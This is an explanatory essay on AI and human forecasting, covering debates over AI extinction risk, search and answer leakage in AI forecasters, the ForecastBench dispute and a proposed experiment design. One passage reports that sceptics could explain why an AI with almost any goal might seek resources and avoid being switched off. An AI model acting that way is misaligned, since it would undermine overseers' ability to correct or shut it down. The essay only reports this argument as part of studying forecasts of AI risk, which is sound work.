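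Access to an AI company's files could resemble either case. Reading a launch calendar takes little skill, but thousands of internal messages about a training run are more like the handicappers' charts. A generalist who read them all might become more confident without becoming more accurate.

### Months of argument

People also pass on information by arguing. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts could win prizes for persuading each other, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports only "minimal convergence" after they exchanged millions of words. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. For an AI catastrophe, which includes disasters short of extinction, the medians were 12 and 2.13 percent.

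Some people doubted that the superforecasters had absorbed the case for worrying about AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments before and had to consider them alongside a dozen other questions. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted being unprepared to explain why AI was underhyped, having mostly forgotten that smart people disagreed. Another participant noticed that team members commented less as the months went on.

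The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration on AI risk was partly a test of this explanation, according to *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people concerned about it. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Members of the two groups also met in pairs every two weeks to summarise each other's views.

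The table shows the chance each group gave to AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth in percentage points, nearly all of it because the concerned group's median fell. The sceptics as a group did not clearly move in either direction. Five raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error, which is how their median rose while their mean fell.

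Going from 0.10 percent to 25 percent multiplies the odds by about 330, so a sceptic would need evidence about 330 times more likely in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't. The move from 0.10 to 0.12 percent corresponds to evidence only 1.2 times more likely. Even a strong argument, one that tripled the odds, would have left the median sceptic at 0.3 percent.

The organisers had also chosen people because they disagreed. They accepted only sceptics who had put the chance of extinction below 1 percent in the 2022 tournament, and they expected the concerned group to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. This left out people in the middle, who might have been easier to persuade.

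### Rejected or never absorbed

If the sceptics understood the arguments and rejected them, more access to the same arguments wouldn't help. If they never took them in, we can learn little from the debates about how much information helps forecasters.

The 2023 project is fairly good evidence that the sceptics understood the concerned group's arguments. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written for itself. The sceptics could explain, for example, why an AI with almost any goal might try to gain resources and avoid being switched off. They also expected AI to become very capable. They gave a median 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at over 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, compared with 88 percent for the concerned group.

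The two groups differed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics generally thought that the world changes slowly and that killing everyone would be hard, and they distrusted theoretical arguments. These look more like objections to the arguments than gaps in knowledge.

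However, a person can summarise an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and Rosenberg and colleagues accept that deeper understanding might take longer than eight weeks. Some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them or got the facts wrong. Eighty hours is a lot of time to spend on a forecasting question but very little for learning a technical field, and one sceptic wrote, in a forecast about the price of computing power, "I'm operating completely outside of my area of expertise here".

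On balance, "understood and rejected" is the better explanation for the 2023 project. But the 2022 tournament covered many topics and its discussions faded, so it is still quite possible that the superforecasters there never absorbed the arguments.

Neither side may have moved much also simply because the arguments contained few new observations. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one clearly cited a better understanding of the evidence, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Between 2025 and 2026, after another year of visible progress, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact. News seems to change forecasts about AI more than debate does, and company insiders get news early.

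Small shifts are common even when scientists work with their critics on new experiments. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of participants' answers described a change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent amounted to "it's complicated".

Both projects measured agreement rather than accuracy, so even if the sceptics had moved to 10 percent, the groups might only have agreed on a less accurate forecast.

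### The same model with and without search

Researchers can ask the same AI model the same forecasting question with and without access to the news, a test they can't run on people. Removing one part of a system this way to see what it contributes is called an ablation.

*AIA Forecaster* compared the same system with and without search on 498 questions from ForecastBench. Its Brier score was 0.123 without search and 0.114 with the best search method, an improvement of about 7 percent. The improvement depended a good deal on how the model searched. When it had to write three queries in advance, one of the two search services improved its score by only 0.001. The same service helped more when the model could choose each query after reading the earlier results. This difference may explain why some earlier studies found that search didn't help.

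The team also tried giving the model market prices, using only questions taken from prediction markets.

| What the forecast used | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The model alone | 0.116 |
| The model and the market price | 0.103 |
| The market price, copied unchanged | 0.096 |
| The model and search | 0.085 |
| The model, search and the market price | 0.075 |

A market price sums up what many traders know, so it can partly replace search. But without search, the model had only old knowledge with which to adjust the price, and it would have done better to copy it. With search, the model's judgement combined with the price easily beat the price alone.

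Search made a far larger difference in a live test. In August 2025 the system forecast open markets, 64 of which closed by the 26th. On those it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The score without search is worse than answering 50 percent every time would earn, so the model must often have been confidently wrong. Its built-in knowledge ended more than a year before the test, and a market that closes within days is likely to depend on recent news. Removing search worsened its score far less on ForecastBench, where many questions dated from much closer to the end of the model's knowledge.

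The system also improved through changes other than adding search. On the 498 questions, a single forecast with search scored about 0.118. Averaging ten forecasts, resolving disagreements between them and correcting the final probability lowered the score to 0.108. That improvement of about 0.011 is slightly larger than the 0.009 gained from search, but the two can't be separated completely because the system resolved disagreements partly by searching again.

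When a supervising model only read the ten forecasts and gave its own answer, it scored 0.117, worse than their plain average of 0.114 (lower scores are better). When it could look up the facts on which the forecasts disagreed, and changed the average only if it was very confident, it scored 0.1125, better than the plain average.

Metaculus has studied a wider range of AI forecasters, because anyone can enter a bot in its tournaments. Its survey of 39 bot makers in autumn 2025 found a correlation of 0.42 between the number of research sources a bot used and its score. Prize winners used an average of 1.75 sources, and the others used 1. With only 39 bots, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.65. The correlation also doesn't show that the sources caused the better scores, because people who add more sources probably put more work into everything else as well. Winners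 also made about 28 calls to a language model per question, while the others made about 7.

No single search service gave bots a consistent advantage over three seasons. In the first four tournaments, the choice of base model (the language model a bot runs on) made the biggest difference. Simple bots that asked a leading model for a forecast with one prompt sometimes finished in the top five. By autumn 2025, 34 of the 39 bot makers used a leading model, and differences in the rest of the design started to show only then. The five best bots with extra components for research and checking beat plain versions of the same models, and Metaculus equates the margin to about nine months of progress in base models.

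This apparent advantage of skill over information may partly reflect newer information, because a newer base model usually reasons better and has also learned from more recent text.

### When the answer leaks

Most tests of AI forecasters are backtests, in which researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to hide everything published after a chosen date. This is much faster than waiting for new events to happen, but a model may still see later information and look like a skilled forecaster when it has only read the answer.

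Search engines are a common source of leaks because they often return the current version of an old page. *AIA Forecaster* describes a search for information about a fashion company's shares as of July 2024. The results included the July 2025 share price, taken from a live display on the page. A search for a chess player's rating, with the same cut-off, returned the result of a 2025 tournament.

The team estimated that about 1.65 percent of its search results leaked information. To see whether this mattered, it removed every forecast that an automatic checker had flagged, and the score changed only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. It then replaced the forecasts on the most suspicious questions with 50 percent, which gave a score of 0.1166. Leaks therefore don't seem to explain the system's results.

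Leaks did explain the apparent success of another model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On a harder set of 1,610 questions, it scored 0.108 (lower is better), ahead of every other model in the comparison and the market, which scored 0.111. But 17 percent of its news queries had leaked later information, affecting 57 percent of the questions, and the team called its performance "a mirage".

A fairly small number of leaked answers could have produced gpt-oss-120b's score. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.124 on the same questions. If gpt-oss-120b was no better than o3, leaked answers to only about 13 percent of the questions would have been enough to bring its score to 0.108.

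A model may also have learned the outcome in training, and telling it to ignore the outcome doesn't work well. In one experiment, the Brier scores of models told to ignore an outcome they had learned differed by 52 percent from those of models that hadn't learned it. Live tests like the one with 64 markets avoid both problems, but they tend to be small, and in that test the system's lead over the market could have been due to chance.

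### From models to people

The search results show that a forecaster with stale knowledge needs current information, however well it reasons. That is relevant to superforecasters who don't follow AI, but they can catch up by reading the news. The tests compared public news with no news, and no forecaster in them had the confidential information that an insider has in addition to public news.

Giving the model the market price is a slightly better comparison, because the model could already search but might not have found the price itself. Adding the price improved its score from 0.085 to 0.075, or about 12 percent. Knowing a company's secrets could help much more than this on some questions and not at all on others.

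People and models also make different mistakes with what they read. The handicappers became overconfident, while the language models' forecasts in *AIA Forecaster* were too cautious, with too many near 50 percent. The team corrected this with a formula that raises a 70 percent forecast to about 81 percent. The same correction would have made Oskamp's readers even more overconfident. A model can also process hundreds of articles without fatigue, so its forecasts may keep improving with new material long after a person's have stopped.

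One result about models probably does apply to people. On Daily Oracle, a benchmark of questions about news events, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about 21 percent over four years as their training data aged. Letting them look up recent articles reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it. Perhaps the models could find the latest facts but lacked the background to interpret them. A generalist given a company's files might have the same problem, and an AI researcher reading them would be less likely to.

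## How to design a fair test

A dispute in the summer of 2026 shows how easily a comparison between forecasters can go wrong. The organisation behind a leading forecasting benchmark announced that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, and the company that sells superforecasters' predictions replied that the comparison was unfair. Most of the disputed faults would also spoil a comparison between human forecasters.

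### The ForecastBench dispute

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program writes from records such as share prices and counts of protests. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. A system from Cassi AI is the first to rank above superforecasters on market questions.

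"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance 41 percent of the time. The figure is about 15 percent for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Results like these are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for one side.

Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems kept improving and answered later questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledge in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had not answered any of the same questions as the superforecasters. ForecastBench compares forecasters who answered different questions by adjusting their scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts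 the squared error of the market price, so a forecaster who scores 0.10 where the price scored 0.12 gets −0.02. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from everyone's results, using AI models that answered questions in the intervening period to connect the human results from 2024 with those of the 2026 systems. The method is reasonable, but the institute that runs ForecastBench warns that the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time.

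The original comparison, in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), was much fairer because 39 superforecasters and 17 language models answered the same 200 questions in the same period. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.096, and the best model scored 0.122.

Even then, the superforecasters worked under constraints that Good Judgment considers unrealistic. Each had nine days to answer 20 questions, but every dataset question required eight forecasts, from a week ahead to ten years ahead, so a typical participant had to give nearly 100 probabilities. Each question got about eight forecasters, whereas Good Judgment normally uses 16 or more and lets them update their forecasts. Good Judgment also complains that they didn't work in teams, but this is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts from about halfway through.

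A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post complained that the comparison was instead unfair to the model, because a single model had to compete with the median of a group. Both complaints can be right, because the superforecasters had fewer colleagues than usual but still more than the model had.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026. That would address the objection that the existing forecasts are old, but it wouldn't settle the other objections unless the design also changed.

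### When everyone can see the market price

Good Judgment also objected that ForecastBench shows AI systems the market price, which some simply copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. But *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) points out that the superforecasters saw prices too. One of them explained a forecast by saying that the market's 36 percent seemed about right.

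Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price and found that 442 were significantly less accurate. None was reliably more accurate after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, which slightly overstates the result. ForecastBench shows entries one price but scores them against the price ten days later, when forecasts are due, and the later price is more accurate (0.077 against 0.084). Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than a forecaster who copied it.

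The superforecasters, with a lead of 0.0173, and Cassi's system, with a lead of 0.0220, came closest to beating the market. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have been settled, so their lead could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0016 to 0.0354. Cassi's system ranks higher by only 0.0047, and each lead is uncertain by several times that amount.

If a test gives forecasters the market price, their scores may reveal little about their own skill. ForecastBench reports accuracy on an index where always answering 50 percent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Its own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Anyone who saw only the 68.1 might think the models were fairly good forecasters.

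*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) shows that subtracting the market price's score from every forecaster's score doesn't solve this. If everyone answers the same questions, the subtraction removes the same amount from each score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Vaticinus, which develops forecasting systems, instead measured whether adding a forecaster's probability to a statistical model that already included the price improved the model's fit. Leading AI models added almost nothing over 25 rounds. Superforecasters added a good deal, but that result comes only from the 2024 round.

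Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on US interest-rate decisions, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. In September 2025 the superforecasters were certain of a cut, and the market put the probability in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a 92 percent forecast had a Brier score only 0.0064 worse than a certain one. With eight scheduled decisions a year, it would take a long time to show that a lead of that size was more than luck.

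### A better contest that still can't settle the matter

Metaculus avoids several of these faults in its own tournaments. In spring 2026 it compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the same 99 questions. It combined each team's forecasts in the same way and hid the professionals' answers from the bots. In an earlier season, Metaculus drew the professionals' questions at random from the bots' questions, so neither side could pick its favourite subjects. It gave the professionals two days for each question.

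The professionals won by 1.25 points per question on Metaculus's scale, down from about 20 a year earlier. The plausible range for the 1.25-point lead was from a loss of 2.37 to a win of 4.87. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they led the next tournament by 0.26 points. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear by chance more than 90% of the time.

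The result also depends on whether the test compares individuals or teams. In spring, nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, although the two teams were nearly level. Perhaps the bots made more varied mistakes and so gained more from being combined. The choice of team members matters just as much. In summer, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

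Open competitions don't control what information each forecaster can use. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026. Mantic, which builds such systems, gives its AI paywalled specialist data. If a system like that wins, nobody can tell how much of its success came from judgement rather than from the extra data.

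### Three groups and three levels of access

A test of the generalist claim would start by recruiting superforecasters, AI specialists and generalists. The generalists are the hardest to define. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander doubts that superforecasters would do better on strange, long-run questions than "the smart people who you personally trust". Researchers could therefore find generalists by asking people from business, government, science and journalism to name someone whose judgement they trust, then excluding anyone with a job in AI or a record in forecasting tournaments. They would need to collect the names before anyone makes a forecast, because otherwise people could be counted as having good judgement just because their forecasts did well.

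All three groups would first answer questions on subjects other than AI, and nobody would be dropped for a bad score. This would measure forecasting skill separately from knowledge of AI, since a specialist may have both.

The researchers would then assign the members of each group at random to one of three levels of access.

- **Public sources.** Forecasters search for themselves.
- **Briefing.** They can also read a summary of the best public evidence on each question.
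- **Confidential data.** They get the briefing and internal material from AI companies, such as test results for unreleased models, launch plans, computing budgets and current revenue.

This makes nine cells, and forecasters in every cell answer the same questions. This is a factorial design, meaning that it combines every level of one factor with every level of another. Including the briefing makes it possible to measure two effects of information separately. Comparing the first two information levels shows what people lose by having to find public evidence themselves, and comparing the last two shows what secret information adds.

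Randomising large numbers of forecasters is practical. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that compared two kinds of prediction market using more than 1,300 people and 147 questions. But researchers can randomly assign only access to information, not skill, so a difference between superforecasters and other volunteers may also reflect spare time, motivation or anything else on which the groups differ.

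### Reading the scores

Suppose the nine cells had the following Brier scores. The numbers are invented.

| | Public sources | Briefing | Confidential data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| AI specialists | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Generalists | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| **Average** | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.14 | |

The effect of information is the average improvement from the first column to the third, which is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06. The briefing accounts for 0.02 of this and the confidential data for 0.04.

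The effect of skill is the average gap between generalists and superforecasters, or 0.19 − 0.16 = 0.03. The gap between generalists and specialists, 0.02, is harder to interpret because it may come from knowledge, skill or both. If specialists forecast no better than generalists on the questions about other subjects, their lead on AI probably comes from knowledge.

The interaction shows whether one group benefits more from information than another. Writing S for a cell's score,

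interaction = [S(generalist, public) − S(generalist, confidential)] − [S(superforecaster, public) − S(superforecaster, confidential)].

Here generalists gained 0.03 more than superforecasters, since (0.23 − 0.15) − (0.18 − 0.13) = 0.03. All of that extra gain came from the briefing, which improved the generalists' score by 0.04 and the superforecasters' by 0.01. The secrets helped both groups equally. The most likely explanation would be that superforecasters had already found most of what the briefing contained.

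Generalists with confidential data (0.15) beat superforecasters and specialists with public sources (0.18 and 0.19), but they came last when all three groups had the same data. The generalist claim would therefore be true of forecasters with the access they currently have, but false if they had equal access. These two versions of the claim are easy to confuse, so the researchers should say before the test which one they are testing.

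### What to keep equal

Everyone should answer each question within the same two days, and the briefing and company files should stop at the same date. Everyone should also spend about the same time on each question, say an hour. People with more to read would have less time to think, but that is one of the drawbacks of having extra information.

The test should also control for AI tools. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecast accuracy by 24 to 28 percent. If specialists used a strong model and generalists didn't, the model could account for the whole difference between them. Confidential files can't go into a public chatbot, so all nine cells would have to use the same model on a closed system.

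Forecasters should receive a flat fee plus a bonus based on their own Brier score. A prize for finishing first would encourage them to report more extreme probabilities than they believe, as some superforecasters seem to have done in the IARPA tournament.

Each cell would have ten people, and the researchers would score the median. They should commit to this in advance. In the study of intelligence analysts, the researchers chose their formula after seeing the results. Equal size alone doesn't make groups comparable. In Atanasov and colleagues' main comparison, the choice of people mattered more than the method of asking them. Small groups of proven forecasters beat groups three times as large, while markets and direct polls performed about equally well.

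To address Good Judgment's complaint about teams, the researchers could collect two sets of forecasts. People would first answer alone, then discuss the question with the rest of their cell and answer again. The first set would measure individuals, and the second would come closer to how superforecasters normally work. The researchers could also reopen each question halfway to its deadline and give updated files to those who had access.

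Finally, nobody should be able to affect the outcome of a question they are forecasting. A manager who predicts that a model will launch in March can make sure that it does. Company staff who decide on launches, budgets or published test results can't take part, and no question should depend on the participants' own opinions. People who read the files would also have to avoid betting on prediction markets or trading the companies' shares. Their forecasts should remain sealed until the outcome is known, because a sudden jump to 98 percent could reveal a launch plan.

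### Questions that optimism can't win

A set of questions about AI benchmarks in recent years would have favoured anyone who expected rapid progress, whatever their reasons. The four AI results from the 2022 tournament have this problem. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI has since solved one. When a good forecaster gives events a 5 percent chance, one in 20 should happen. Some experts whom Alexander consulted think the misses on AI are one large mistake, because all AI abilities rise together. Others think starting from base rates works badly for AI. More questions about the same period of AI progress won't settle which explanation is right.

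The questions therefore need to cover subjects where progress may be slow, and some on which AI companies' files are no help.

| Kind of question | Example | How much company files should help |
|---|---|---|
| Company decisions | Will a company release a named model by June? | Very much |
| Benchmarks | Will any model pass a given score within a year? | Much at first, then less |
| Revenue | Will a company's annualized revenue pass a given figure? | Much at first, then less |
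| Adoption | Will a given share of law firms use AI to draft contracts? | A little |
| Regulation | Will a legislature pass a given restriction? | A little |
| Other technologies | Will the cost of clean hydrogen fall below a given price? | Not at all |

The last row works like a placebo in a drug trial. If people given AI companies' files also got better at forecasting hydrogen prices, something other than the files must have helped them, such as trying harder because they felt trusted.

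Questions about company decisions should make up only a small share of the total, and the researchers should report the results on them separately. With enough of these questions, forecasters in the confidential cells would win without the test measuring anyone's judgement.

The researchers should also set how much each kind of question counts. ForecastBench gives market and dataset questions equal weight overall, but the superforecasters were scored on 57 settled market questions and 521 dataset questions. Each market question therefore affects their overall score about nine times as much as a dataset question.

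All three groups could propose questions, along with officials and companies that use forecasts, so that no single group chooses the questions. The researchers would then pick questions of each kind at random from the proposals. For a quantity such as revenue, they could ask about thresholds below, on and above the recent trend, so that people who expect fast growth score better when it happens and worse when it doesn't.

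Even so, AI progress might speed up across the board during the test, which would favour optimistic forecasters regardless of skill. One way to check for this is to shift all the superforecasters' probabilities towards faster progress by the same amount in log odds, choosing the amount that gives the best score. If the specialists beat these adjusted forecasts, they must know something about which technologies will advance; otherwise, their advantage may just be optimism. The check is deliberately hard on the specialists because the adjustment is chosen using the outcomes.

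A fair test also needs questions on which people's forecasts can differ. Half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so even an excellent forecaster can gain little on them. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Astral Codex Ten puts the gap in Brier score between answering 50 percent and good forecasting at 0.04 on sports and 0.13 on Metaculus. A lead of 0.02 would be half of that gap on sports and about a sixth on Metaculus. A small pilot could identify questions on which nearly everyone already agrees.

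The test should score two baselines, no change and trend extrapolation, alongside the human forecasters. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either, so beating the other groups would not by itself show that a group's forecasts were useful. Where a market exists, its price on the forecasting date is a third baseline. That price might reflect insiders' bets, in which case it would reveal some private information to forecasters in the public-sources cells.

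### How many questions it would take

The number of questions depends on the size of the difference worth detecting and on how much the difference varies from question to question. Suppose the researchers want to detect an average gap of 0.02 between two cells, and the gap on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. They want an 80 percent chance of finding a gap that exists (the test's power) and accept a 5 percent chance of announcing one that doesn't. The number of independent questions is then

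n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5 percent two-sided significance level and 80 percent power. Detecting a gap half as large would require four times the sample size, n.

But questions about AI aren't independent. Suppose they come in clusters of ten, such as ten questions that all depend on how good next year's models are, and the gaps within a cluster have a correlation of 0.3. The required number then grows by a factor of

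1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7,

which brings it to about 1,630.

Ten questions in such a cluster provide as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Adding more barely helps, because even an unlimited number would provide no more information than 3.3 independent questions. Researchers would learn much more from a question about hospitals or hydrogen than from another benchmark question.

The standard deviation of 0.15 is an assumption. Dominus's range for the superforecasters' lead over the market implies a value near 0.065, which would reduce the requirement to about 83 independent questions. However, those superforecasters had seen a market price and probably stayed fairly close to it. Two groups with very different information would disagree more. If an insider says 98 percent, an outsider says 40 percent and the event happens, their scores on that question differ by 0.36.

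| What the test should detect | Standard deviation | Independent questions | In clusters of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.02 between two cells | 0.15 | 440 | 1,630 |
| Gap of 0.04 between two cells | 0.15 | 110 | 410 |
| Gap of 0.02, cells that mostly agree | 0.065 | 83 | 310 |
| Interaction of 0.02 | 0.21 | 880 | 3,270 |
| Interaction of 0.03 | 0.21 | 390 | 1,450 |

Measuring an interaction takes more questions than measuring a single gap because an interaction is the difference between two gaps, each of which varies randomly. If these variations are unrelated, as assumed in the table, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.15 × √2 ≈ 0.21.

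A test with 99 independent questions, as many as Metaculus used in spring, and a standard deviation of 0.15 could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.042 or more. In the invented results above, it would probably detect the benefit of full access for superforecasters but miss their lead over generalists who had the same confidential data.

The full test is large but not unreasonably so. Ninety people would each answer 1,630 questions over three years, or ten or eleven a week. At an hour per question and $50 an hour, their time would cost about $7.3 million. Only 30 of them would need to see confidential material.

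### Objections to the test

The most serious practical objection is that nobody can share full access. A company won't show outsiders everything, rival companies have good reasons not to pool their secrets, and staff learn things from conversations that are never written down. The test could therefore measure only the value of a particular package of documents. Full access might help less than that package, because it might be harder to use than a good selection, and extra facts did not make the handicappers more accurate. The researchers could give half of the confidential cells a short digest and the other half a large archive to see which worked better.

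A game might come closer to giving forecasters full access to information. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasts on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, because researchers can replay a game from a saved position and observe the whole range of outcomes. The institute wants to know whether AI can predict the effect of changing one thing. Researchers could use the same set-up to show some forecasters every player's hidden plans and others only what one player sees. This would measure how much complete information helps people of different skill levels, although a game is far simpler than the AI industry.

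Finding information is itself a skill, so giving everyone a briefing removes part of what makes superforecasters good. The test therefore keeps a column in which people search for themselves, which is the relevant one for deciding whom to hire. The briefing column is a narrower test of judgement, and its results depend on who writes the briefings. One writer who expects rapid progress and another who doesn't could draft them together. A third person could check every figure, because one wrong number can do a lot of harm, as happened with the outdated hacking score in the 2025 survey.

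The hardest objection to answer is that questions lasting a few months may reveal little about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no relation to people's views on extinction. Alexander knows of only one encouraging study of forecasts over as long as 25 years. The researchers could ask the same question at several time horizons, as ForecastBench does, and see how the advantages of access and skill change. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. The researchers could measure the value of access in the same way, by how much earlier it lets someone reach a given accuracy. If company files no longer helped on the two-year questions, there would be little reason to expect them to help with 2050. If they still helped, the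 case for insiders on long-run questions would be stronger, but still an extrapolation.

### Which results would support each view

The researchers can also test the view that forecasters and specialists should work together, without recruiting anyone else. They can select five superforecasters and five specialists with the same level of access and compute the median of the forecasts these ten people made alone. Repeating this with many random selections would prevent one lucky combination from deciding the result.

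| View | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | Superforecasters lead at every level of access, and with public sources they match the others with secrets | Their lead disappears on AI questions or once everyone has the briefing |
| Domain knowledge first | Specialists beat superforecasters with the same briefing, including where technology disappoints | Specialists win only when progress is fast |
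| Information first | Generalists with confidential data beat both other groups with public sources, and at least match them when all have the data | Confidential data raises confidence but not accuracy, or helps only with company decisions |
| Forecasters and specialists together | Mixed groups of ten beat groups of ten superforecasters and of ten specialists | One of the unmixed groups does as well or better |

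The second part of the information-first result is hard to meet. Generalists with the files could beat everyone without them just because the files were useful, and a superforecaster with the same files might do better still. There would be reason to prefer the generalists themselves, apart from their access, only if they kept up with superforecasters who had the same files.

The results could partly support more than one view. In the invented table, superforecasters lead in every column, as the judgement-first view predicts, but access to secrets improves forecasts by more than the gap between any two groups. On those numbers, a company choosing someone to read its own files would pick a superforecaster. An outsider choosing whose forecast to believe would do better with a generalist who had read the files than with a superforecaster who hadn't, if the generalist could speak freely.
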